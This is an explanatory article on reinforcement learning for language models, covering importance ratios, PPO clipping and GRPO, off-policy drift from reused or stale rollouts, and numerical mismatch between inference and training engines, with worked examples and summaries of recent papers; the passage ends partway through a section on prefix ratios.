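# Off-policy drift in reinforcement learning for language models, and whether smoothing or filtering importance ratios helps

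## What is an importance ratio, and why does training need one?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and changing the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, mostly to improve their mathematics, programming and instruction-following. The model generates its own training data by answering a set of prompts. An automatic checker or a separate reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters. The cycle then repeats with fresh answers.

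The model being trained is seldom exactly the same as the model that wrote the answers it learns from, and off-policy drift is the growing difference between them. Training usually corrects for this with an importance ratio, which is the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. These ratios are noisy, and some training runs collapse, which means the reward falls and does not recover. Researchers have tried smoothing the ratios, pooling them, capping them and discarding the extreme ones. They disagree about how much this helps, and some doubt that the ratios are necessary at all.

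### A language model as a policy

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), applies this definition to language models. The situation is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, and the action is the next token, $y_t$. A model with parameters $\theta$ is then a policy $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. A complete response generated for training is a rollout, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In most work on reasoning, the rollout gets its score $R$ only at the end, when a checker compares the final answer with a known one and gives 1 or 0.

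Training should raise the expected score. Nobody can differentiate a checker, or a random choice of tokens, so the optimiser needs an indirect route to the gradient. The policy gradient provides one. The expected score is a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y) \;=\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

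The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so we can estimate it from a batch of rollouts. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so each token contributes its own gradient term, scaled by the score of the response that contains it.

With scores of 0 and 1, this estimate is correct on average but very noisy, and it never directly lowers the probability of any response. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average score. This adds no bias as long as the baseline does not depend on the action, because probabilities sum to 1 and the expected value of $\nabla \log \pi$ is therefore zero. The result is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response did than the baseline. Training then makes tokens in above-average responses more likely and those in below-average responses less likely.

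Algorithms differ in how they obtain the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) for simulated robots and video games, trains another network to predict it. For language models that network is typically about as large as the policy. The AI company DeepSeek removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

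$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight responses are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, including the correct steps of a solution that went wrong at the end. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on prompts where the scores hardly vary, so a single right response among eight gets 2.65. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division for this reason, but it gives less weight to hard prompts with one rare success.

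### On-policy and off-policy training

The derivation above assumes that the responses come from $\pi_\theta$ with the same parameters at which the gradient is computed. Such data are on-policy, and data from any other policy are off-policy. The sampling policy is the version of the model that generated the text, running in the software used for generation. Papers also call it the behaviour policy or the old policy. The current policy is the version that the optimiser is updating.

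Strictly on-policy training discards each batch of rollouts after one update. Because generation is slow, developers usually make more than one update per batch. Lambert puts common practice at one to four gradient steps. In the mathematics experiments in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each batch held rollouts for 256 prompts, and the optimiser made one update on each of four portions of 64 prompts. By the last portion, the policy had changed three times since generating the responses. The policy being trained may also differ from the one that generated the responses because generation ran on outdated weights or on software that computes slightly different probabilities.

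Papers define "on-policy" differently. Wang and colleagues classify PPO and GRPO as on-policy even when they reuse rollouts, whereas Zhang and colleagues reserve "fully on-policy" for a single update per batch. Under this stricter definition, every update after the first on a batch is off-policy. Lambert describes PPO and GRPO as derived as on-policy algorithms but slightly off-policy in practice, which is probably the most accurate short description.

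### Reweighting the samples

Importance sampling is an old statistical device for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Let $p$ be the distribution of interest, $q$ the one that produced the samples, and $f$ any quantity. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] = \sum_y p(y)\, f(y) = \sum_y q(y)\, \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p}{q}\, f\right].$$

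The identity is exact if $q$ is nonzero wherever $p f$ is nonzero. In training, $p$ is the current policy and $q$ is the sampling policy.

Suppose a policy chooses between action A, which earns a reward of 0, and action B, which earns 1. The sampling policy picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The current policy picks them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so its expected reward is 0.3. A plain average over the old samples gives about 0.1 because it estimates the sampling policy's expected reward. The importance ratios are 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 for A and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for B. Weighting each sample by its ratio gives, on average, 0.9 × 0.78 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.3, which is the current policy's expected reward.

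That figure is an average over many batches, and the estimate from a small batch can be far from it. A batch of ten samples contains one B on average, and exactly one B gives an estimate of 0.3. But about 35% of such batches contain no B, which gives an estimate of 0, and another 19% contain two, which gives 0.6. The variance per sample is 0.81, compared with 0.21 for samples drawn directly from the current policy. The statistician Art Owen writes in his lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) that importance sampling done well can make an intractable problem easy, but that it can also give infinite variance.

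The same reweighting applies to the policy gradient. For a language model the token ratio is

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling policy. An optimiser that maximises the average of $r_t A_t$ over the old samples follows the gradient $r_t A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which is the ordinary policy gradient with each token reweighted. (The token ratio corrects only for the choice of a token after a given beginning. Correcting for the beginning as well takes a product of ratios.)

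In the two-action example, suppose the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of B. The true slope of the expected reward is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Old samples without weights give 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, which has the right sign but is a third of the correct size. Multiplying by the ratio of 3 restores it to 0.21. Zhang and colleagues derive the general form of this error, showing that dropping the weight changes the expected update by the average of $(1 - r_t) A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the old samples. The error is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. Dropping the weight therefore adds bias, but it also removes the extra variance that large ratios cause.

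### Clipping

A correctly weighted objective still gives the optimiser no reason to stop. For a token with a positive advantage, $r_t A_t$ keeps rising as the token becomes likelier, however far the policy has moved from the one that produced the evidence. Schulman and colleagues observed that repeated optimisation on the same samples, without a limit, often led to destructively large updates. Earlier methods imposed a trust region, a limit on how far the current policy may move from the sampling policy, through an explicit constraint that was laborious to compute. PPO approximates one by clipping. For each token it maximises

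$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a typical setting, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The effect depends on the sign of the advantage as well as on the ratio:

| Advantage | Token ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Gradient |
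|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | kept |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | kept |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its ratio has passed the limit in the direction that the advantage favours. If a token from a good response has become 50% more likely than it was at sampling, the objective is flat and the token no longer contributes to the update. If the token has instead become less likely, which can happen because all tokens share the same parameters, its gradient remains and pushes its probability back up. A token from a bad response that has become more likely also keeps its gradient, which pushes its probability down until it is more than 20% below its value at sampling. Clipping does not pull a token back once it has passed the limit, and updates from other tokens can carry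 it further out, so the trust region is soft.

As the table shows, a positive-advantage token never enters the gradient with a weight above 1.2, but the weight of a negative-advantage token whose probability has risen has no upper limit. A ratio of 30 multiplies that token's gradient by 30, which can make training unstable.

GRPO averages the same clipped term over the tokens of each response and then over the group, and subtracts a penalty for distance from a frozen reference model. Many later recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty.

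The original PPO paper tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each, and scaled the scores so that 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the best result on the task. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the best of the alternatives that penalised distance from the old policy averaged 0.74. With neither a clip nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, pulled down by one task (half cheetah) where the policy ended far worse than random. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, far smaller than a language model. The version without a clip or penalty still used the ratio as a weight, so the experiment supports limiting the update but doesn't test whether the weighting helps.

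### The ratio as weight and as trigger

Written out for one token, the gradient of the clipped objective is

$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}} \cdot A_t \cdot r_t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$ is 0 in the two "zero" rows of the table and 1 otherwise. The ratio appears twice. As a factor, it weights the gradient to correct for the sampling policy. Inside $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$, it decides whether the token contributes at all. Zhang and colleagues use this form to remove either job while keeping the other, by setting the factor to 1 or by switching off the indicator.

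The ratio's two uses, as a weight on each sample and as a trigger for clipping, can conflict. In the two-action example, with the average reward as the baseline, B has a positive advantage and a ratio of 3, while A has a negative advantage and a ratio of 0.78. These ratios are exactly right as weights, but they fall outside PPO's limits of 0.8 and 1.2. PPO therefore gives every sample a gradient of zero, because the policy has already moved further than the clip allows on this batch.

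Nor do the two jobs need the same reference policy. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, pointed out that the weight must compare the current policy with the one that generated the data, whereas the limit on movement can refer to any recent version, which they named the proximal policy. Their decoupled objective is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}} \min\big(r_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

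Where the clip is inactive, the proximal policy cancels and the weight is $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{behav}}$, the correct one.

The experiments used 16 video-game environments and held data in a buffer before training on it. Using a recent policy both to compute the weights and to limit the updates gave wrong weights, and training became highly unstable with even slightly stale data. Using the true sampling policy for both gave correct weights but kept updates close to an outdated policy, which slowed learning. The decoupled version lost little performance until the data were about eight rounds of sampling old, or more than 500,000 game steps. On very stale data, though, staying close to the outdated policy became an advantage because it made training more stable.

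At the first update on a fresh batch, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1, provided that the same software computes both probabilities. The weight then has no effect and the clip cannot trigger. If training makes only one update per batch, this is true of every update. *DeepSeekMath* describes such a run, with 64 responses per question and a single update after each round of sampling. This was the first reported use of the objective that made clipped ratios standard for reasoning models, and it had no drift from reuse to correct.

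## Why does the sampling policy differ from the policy being trained?

Few systems keep every importance ratio at 1. Most reuse a batch for several updates, and many update the model while other responses are still being generated. Nearly all use different software for generation and training, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same weights.

### Several updates on one batch

Only the first update on a batch is on-policy, so splitting a batch of 32 prompts into mini-batches of 8 leaves three of the four updates off-policy. Developers accept this because generation is the slow part of training. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts generation at 50–80% of each training step's time.

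The drift depends on the size of the updates as well as their number. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work this out to first order. If $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights since sampling, then

$$\log r_t \approx \Delta^{\top} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so a token's ratio moves when the accumulated update points along that token's own gradient. After $k$ updates at learning rate $\eta$, the size of $\Delta$ depends mainly on the product $\eta k$. In their runs on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, halving the learning rate gave the same curves once they plotted them against $\eta k$. Staleness, which counts updates, is therefore only a rough guide to drift when the learning rates differ.

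Drift from reuse also has a natural limit, because each fresh batch resets it to zero.

### Training while generation continues

In synchronous training, generation and learning take turns, so each step has to wait for its slowest response. Hu and colleagues found that the longest 1% of responses were more than ten times the median length, both on a public mathematics dataset and in production. Extra hardware does not make these responses finish sooner, because the model writes one token after another and memory speed limits how fast it can produce each one. When only a few long responses remain, most of the machines sit idle. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026) put typical hardware use in that situation below 30% in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*.

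Asynchronous systems speed up training by running generation and training on separate processors. Finished responses go into a queue, and the trainer takes a batch whenever enough are ready. In a six-processor comparison in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a synchronous training step took 97 seconds and an asynchronous one took 26. However, by the time the trainer uses a response, it has usually updated the policy since that response was generated.

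New weights also arrive while some responses are half written. Discarding these responses is simple, but it removes the longest ones, which often contain the most useful reasoning. Many systems, including AReaL and PipelineRL, instead interrupt the response, load the new weights and continue from the same token, which is called a partial rollout. A long response may therefore start under version 10 of the model and finish under version 12. After loading the new weights, some engines reprocess everything before that token, because the stored intermediate results came from the old weights, while others save time by reusing those results.

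When several versions of the model write parts of the same response, the token ratio still has a clear meaning if the engine records each token's probability as it generates it. Tong and colleagues point out that this works for one response at a time. A single sampling policy for the entire batch is much harder to define, since different versions may have continued the same prompt and how often each did so depends on system timing. They also note that mixing versions could reduce the variance of the correction, because the later tokens come from newer weights. How best to weight such responses is an open problem.

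DORA, a system by Hu and colleagues, runs several versions of the model side by side so that each response finishes under the version that started it. It adds a new version only after the trainer has received all responses from the oldest one, which caps staleness. On public benchmarks, DORA achieved up to 2.12 times the throughput of synchronous training, with similar learning curves. The company Meituan used it to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a model with roughly 500 billion parameters.

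### Where staleness accumulates

Li, Ling and colleagues measure the staleness of a response as the average over its tokens. Let $v_t$ be the version that wrote token $t$, $c$ the trainer's version when the response was complete, and $j$ its version when the response enters training. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j - v_t) \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t)}_{\text{generation}} \;+\; \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{waiting}}.$$

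Suppose a response has half its tokens from version 10 and half from version 12, finishes when the trainer is at version 12, and enters training at version 15. Averaged over its tokens, its staleness is 4, of which 1 arose during generation and 3 in the queue. Other systems count differently. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, counts from the oldest weights used for any part of a group of responses, which here gives 5. A version may also contain several updates. In one of the mixture-of-experts runs by Li, Ling and colleagues, the trainer made four updates before it sent out new weights.

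To measure the harm, the same researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and admitted only responses with a staleness of at most $k$. They kept the rest of the setup fixed and compared the runs with synchronous training over the first 400 steps. Larger values of $k$ slowed early learning, most clearly at $k = 8$. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, followed a similar pattern. In these Stale-k experiments, the staler runs learned more slowly per step, but not necessarily per hour, because a looser limit also lets the hardware work more of the time.

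Much of the staleness was avoidable. When the engines produced responses faster than the trainer used them, the queue grew and waiting staleness rose with it, while generation staleness stayed fairly stable. The longer queue didn't help, because the trainer was already fully occupied. Li, Ling and colleagues therefore discarded surplus responses, choosing them by waiting time and by how much the probabilities of their earlier tokens had changed. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.3% to 41.3%, compared with 41.1% for synchronous training, and the filter added only about two seconds to each step. In a second setting, where the model could run code, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 47.9%. Synchronous training reached only 45.1% there, so lower staleness can't explain the whole gain.

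### The same weights, different probabilities

Even a run with no reuse and no queue has a mismatch if it uses different software to generate responses and compute gradients, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. BF16, the 16-bit number format in which most developers train language models, keeps about eight significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has the same result. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

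A graphics processor adds up thousands of terms in parallel, in an order that depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang use kernels suited to generating many responses one token at a time, while training software such as FSDP and Megatron processes complete responses at once. A single engine can also switch kernels as the number of simultaneous requests changes, so a token's probability may depend on which other responses were in progress. Many developers increase the mismatch between generation and training by running generation in FP8, an 8-bit format, to save time. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) describes tests in which the mismatch between FP8 generation and BF16 training grew with model size.

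Most tokens have nearly the same probability in the inference engine and the training software, but a few have very different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) includes an example from Qwen3-8B in which the inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights and the same first three words, the training software gave its highest probability to a colon and a line break instead of "that".

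*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was among the first papers to report that this gap turns supposedly on-policy training into off-policy training, and it proposed capping the importance ratio to correct for this. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the collapse of four training runs to the same gap. The runs trained Qwen3-14B to solve problems with tools, and some were on-policy, with one update per batch of 1,024 responses. Gradients suddenly exploded in all four runs, and none of the standard fixes worked.

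Rounding errors have a larger effect in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them and activates only the top few for each token. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding error can change which one runs, and that changes the rest of the computation. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang and passed the text through Megatron. About 10% of the routing decisions differed between the two, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. Tokens whose probabilities differed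 by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found the same contrast in the networks' raw outputs. In the model without experts, the differences between the engines were small and bounded, of the size expected from rounding. The mixture-of-experts model had similar small differences but also a long tail of large ones, which grew heavier as the engines disagreed on routing in more layers.

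Some differences come from poor record-keeping rather than arithmetic. If the engine draws only from the most likely tokens, those tokens' true sampling probabilities are higher than the ones it computes for the full vocabulary. If a system turns a response into text and back into tokens, the trainer may receive different tokens from those the model wrote. Li, Zhou and Lan list several such errors, which can be removed entirely by having the engine report the distribution it actually drew from and pass on the original tokens.

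### Splitting the ratio

Staleness and engine mismatch combine by multiplication. Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the sampling policy as the inference engine runs it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the same weights evaluated by the training software, and $\pi_\theta$ the current policy, also in the training software. For each token,

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{engine}}.$$

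The staleness factor covers every change in the weights since sampling, whether the batch was being reused or waiting in the queue. The engine factor compares two calculations that use identical weights, and later updates don't change it for a given token.

Suppose the engine sampled a token with probability 0.50, the trainer's copy of the old weights gives it 0.40, and the current policy gives it 0.48. The staleness factor is 0.48/0.40 = 1.2, the engine factor is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, and their product is 0.96. An algorithm that uses only the trainer's probabilities treats the token as 20% more likely than when it was sampled, which is PPO's usual clipping limit, even though the token is actually 4% less likely.

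Separating the factors requires $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the trainer must process every response once more with the old weights. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates this extra pass at about a quarter of the training computation. In an asynchronous run the trainer must also keep the old weights. Many implementations instead use the weights from the start of the current batch, so the ratio misses all the drift that occurred while responses were in the queue. Li, Zhou and Lan tested an extreme case on number puzzles, never refreshing the sampling policy during 40 training steps. PPO with the start-of-batch weights as its reference ended at 0% accuracy, below the untrained model's 8.2%. A method that weighted tokens by their capped total ratio reached 20.9%, and on-policy training reached 46.5%. The PPO runs also made four updates per batch,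 which probably contributed to the drop.

In those experiments, the engine mismatch with FP8 generation stayed near 0.02 per token in the log ratio, or about 2%. With stale weights, the staleness factor started smaller than the engine mismatch, overtook it by step 5 and grew about a hundredfold over the run. Li, Zhou and Lan conclude that engine mismatch biases each update by a roughly constant amount, whereas drift from staleness can compound, because a biased update moves the policy further from the one that generated the data.

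Other researchers dispute that engine mismatch is constant. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), its size depends strongly on the model's current weights, and smaller updates suppress it. Qi and colleagues also saw it grow before every collapse in their experiments. These findings may be compatible, since Li, Zhou and Lan deliberately kept their runs short enough to avoid collapse. The mismatch may be steady in healthy training and grow only when a run begins to fail.

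### Removing engine mismatch alone

A mismatch that grows before a collapse could be a cause or a symptom. To find out which, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match those of the FSDP training software bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the trainer. Its kernels are also batch-invariant, meaning they add numbers in the same order however many responses the engine is processing.

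The first experiments used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient with one update per batch. This rules out drift from reuse, and there is no clipping to hide the effects. The larger test trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The only difference between the two runs was the engine that generated the responses:

| Rollout engine | Training reward | AIME 2024 reward |
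|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

Only the engine differed between the runs, so this is much stronger evidence of a causal effect than seeing the mismatch rise before a collapse. A run with the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the same qualitative result. The vLLM runs did not correct for the mismatch, so the comparison shows what happens when developers ignore it. All the main experiments were on mathematics.

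vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a similar pair of engines that the vLLM and TorchTitan teams had built for Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 steps on school mathematics problems, the run in which both engines computed identical probabilities reached a higher reward, and in fewer steps, than the run in which their probabilities differed.

### Why recomputing and passing through both fail

PPO and GRPO divide by an old probability when they compute the importance ratio. A developer can recompute that probability in the training software, which gives $\pi_{\text{old}}$, or use the one the inference engine recorded, $\mu_{\text{old}}$. The VeXact study compared both options by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, splitting batches of 64 prompts into mini-batches of 16. It used a test set by Qi and colleagues containing only problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80%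 of the time. A model trained with a sound algorithm should come close to solving all of them.

Training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. With passed-through probabilities, it fell to roughly 0.4 but did not collapse completely. Runs with two more random seeds supported the same conclusion.

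Recomputing fails because it leaves the engine factor out of the weight. In the example above, the token receives a weight of 1.2 when the correct one is 0.96. Tokens that the engine favours appear in the data more often than the trainer's probabilities imply, and the weight does not correct for this. The resulting error shifted the loss differently for tokens from good and bad responses, and more strongly for the bad ones. The estimated divergence between the current and recomputed old policies, which is the usual warning signal, stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

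Using the engine's probabilities gives the correct total ratio, but the gradient still comes from the training software. An update that makes a good token more likely in the training software may therefore fail to do so in the engine, which generates the next responses. In a test over the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics, 17.3% of tokens had moved in the wrong direction for their advantage after each update, while with VeXact every token had moved in the right direction. The VeXact result is surprising because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update for one can push another the wrong way even without rounding errors. The explanation that updates fail to carry over to the engine is plausible, but ten steps on a small model are weak evidence for it.

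Passing engine noise through to the importance ratio also interferes with clipping, because the noise can put a token outside the clipping range before training has changed anything. If a token from a bad response has an engine factor of 0.75, PPO removes its gradient at the first update, as though training had already lowered the token's probability enough.

Reweighting can correct the gradient for the trained policy, but users will run the model in the inference engine, where the same weights behave slightly differently. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap. Algorithmic corrections don't close this gap, but they can still help. In the VeXact experiments, a combination of capping and rejecting responses came close to the matched run.

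### Fixes at the source

The simplest fix is to switch from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 has ten fraction bits and five exponent bits, compared with seven and eight in BF16, so it is eight times as precise. The next number it can represent after 256 is 256.25, so both orders of addition in the earlier example give 258. Qi and colleagues found that using FP16 for both generation and training made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. On their test set, ordinary GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% or 84% accuracy, depending on the training framework, and then collapsed. The best correction in BF16 reached 95% but learned slowly. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with the uncapped ratio outperformed every BF16 method, and accuracy reached 99%.

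The improvement also appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model and with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and FP16 ran as fast as BF16. But FP16 cannot hold numbers above about 66,000, and it rounds very small gradients to zero. Training software handles small gradients by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing the gradients by it afterwards. Qi and colleagues warn that extremely large models might still exceed the upper limit. BF16 training was also stable when 32-bit precision was used only for generation, but generation then took almost three times as long. LMSYS instead used lower precision, with FP8 for both training and generation, which removes the mismatch due to quantisation because both round in the same format.

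For mixture-of-experts models, the usual fix is routing replay. The inference engine records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer activates the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to learn. In tests by Ma and colleagues, routing replay halved the KL divergence to 0.00075 and made large disagreements about ten times rarer, bringing the mismatch close to that of a model without experts. It slowed training by 3.45%.

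Estimates vary of how much replay reduces the mismatch and how much it slows training. In *Relax* (2026), a report on another training system, replay reduced the mismatch by about 38%. It made each step 32% longer in the widely used veRL framework but only 1.9% longer in the new system, which moves the routing records in the background. All four runs, with and without replay, followed the same reward curve, so reducing the mismatch did not visibly improve learning in these runs.

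Replay also requires the trainer to keep using the experts chosen at sampling time, even after training has changed which experts the router would choose. *PR2* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for keeping the ratio well defined, and proposes replaying a prediction of the updated routing instead. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the bias that results from computing the gradient for experts that the current model might no longer choose. This problem is likely to be larger for older responses, so replay suits fresh data better than data from a long queue.

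Batch-invariant kernels with shared model code are the only fix here that removes engine mismatch completely, but they also slow training the most. The matched run by the vLLM and TorchTitan teams was 2.4 times slower than the ordinary one. It also relied on two copies of the model code, and any small change to one would bring the mismatch back. Faster kernels may reduce the slowdown. DeepSeek developed batch-invariant attention and matrix multiplication for its V4 model in 2026, which the VeXact study cites as evidence that such kernels can work at scale.

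Routing replay is the most common choice in the technical reports of 2026. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says that, of the changes specific to mixture-of-experts models, replay is the most important for stable reinforcement learning. ZAYA1-8B activates one expert per layer, so a single changed routing decision replaces the layer's only active expert. *T1* (2026), on an agent that works in a computer terminal, combines replay with a system that passes the original tokens to the trainer. RadixArk includes both in Miles, along with an optional mode that aligns the two engines. Li, Ling and colleagues, however, switched replay off for their mixture-of-experts runs, and their filtered asynchronous training remained competitive with synchronous training.

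Even if the engines matched perfectly, the staleness factor would remain in any asynchronous run. Miles and DORA only limit it. Miles discards groups of responses that have become too old, and DORA does not start a new version until the oldest responses have arrived.

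## Which correction would be exact, and why is it not used?

Limiting staleness keeps drift small but doesn't remove it, so the update still needs a correction. The token ratio corrects only the choice of the next token, but the sampling policy also generated the text before it, which the current policy might rarely generate. The exact correction is a product of token ratios, which is right on average but far too noisy for long responses.

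### The prefix ratio

Let $r_t$ be the total ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu_{\text{old}}$ for token $t$. Let $A_t$ be the advantage of that single token: the expected final score once the token is in place, minus the expected score before it, with the current policy writing the rest. If the current policy had also written the responses, the gradient would be

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{1:t} \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

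Each term depends only on the first $t$ tokens. Importance sampling over those $t$ tokens turns the sum into an average over the sampling policy's responses. With $g_t$ short for the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability, the result is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\text{old}}}\big[r_{1:t}\, A_t\, g_t\big], \qquad r_{1:t} = \prod_{i=1}^{t} r_i.$$

The weight $r_{1:t}$ is the prefix ratio, which for the 500th token is the product of 500 token ratios. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) prove this result for language models in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*.

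A response of two tokens shows what each possible weight does. As in the earlier example, the sampling policy starts with B with probability 0.1, and the current policy with probability 0.3. The second token is C or D. After B, the sampling policy picks D with probability 0.5 and the current policy with probability 0.6. Only the response BD earns a reward, of 1. Each choice has its own parameter, the log-odds of B and the log-odds of D after B. The table gives the average slope for each parameter when both tokens receive the final reward as their score:

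| Weight | Slope for B | Slope for D after B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Token ratio | 0.105 | 0.024 |
| Prefix ratio | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Product over the whole response | 0.126 | 0.072 |
| True slope | 0.126 | 0.072 |

For the second token, the token ratio recovers only a third of the true slope. It corrects for D having become more likely, but not for B, which comes first in 10% of the old responses and would come first in 30% of new ones. The prefix ratio includes this factor of 3.

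Even the prefix ratio is not exact for the first token. The theorem assumes an advantage calculated for the current policy, which correctly completes a response starting with B 60% of the time, but the recorded rewards come from the sampling policy, which did so only 50% of the time. GRPO and similar methods give every token the final score of its response, so the exact weight for each token is the product of the token ratios over the whole response, including later tokens. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) start from this form of the gradient in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, but consider it usually unworkable because the probabilities of whole responses vary so widely.

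### What the token ratio leaves out

Using token ratios alone gives the exact gradient of a different objective. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that this surrogate objective evaluates each of the current policy's token choices with the sampling policy writing the text before and after it. In the two-token example, the sampling policy's expected reward is 0.05. The reward would rise by 0.10 if the current policy chose only the first token, and by 0.01 if it chose only the second. The surrogate adds these gains to 0.05 to get 0.16. The current policy actually earns 0.18, because it chooses both tokens and the gains compound.

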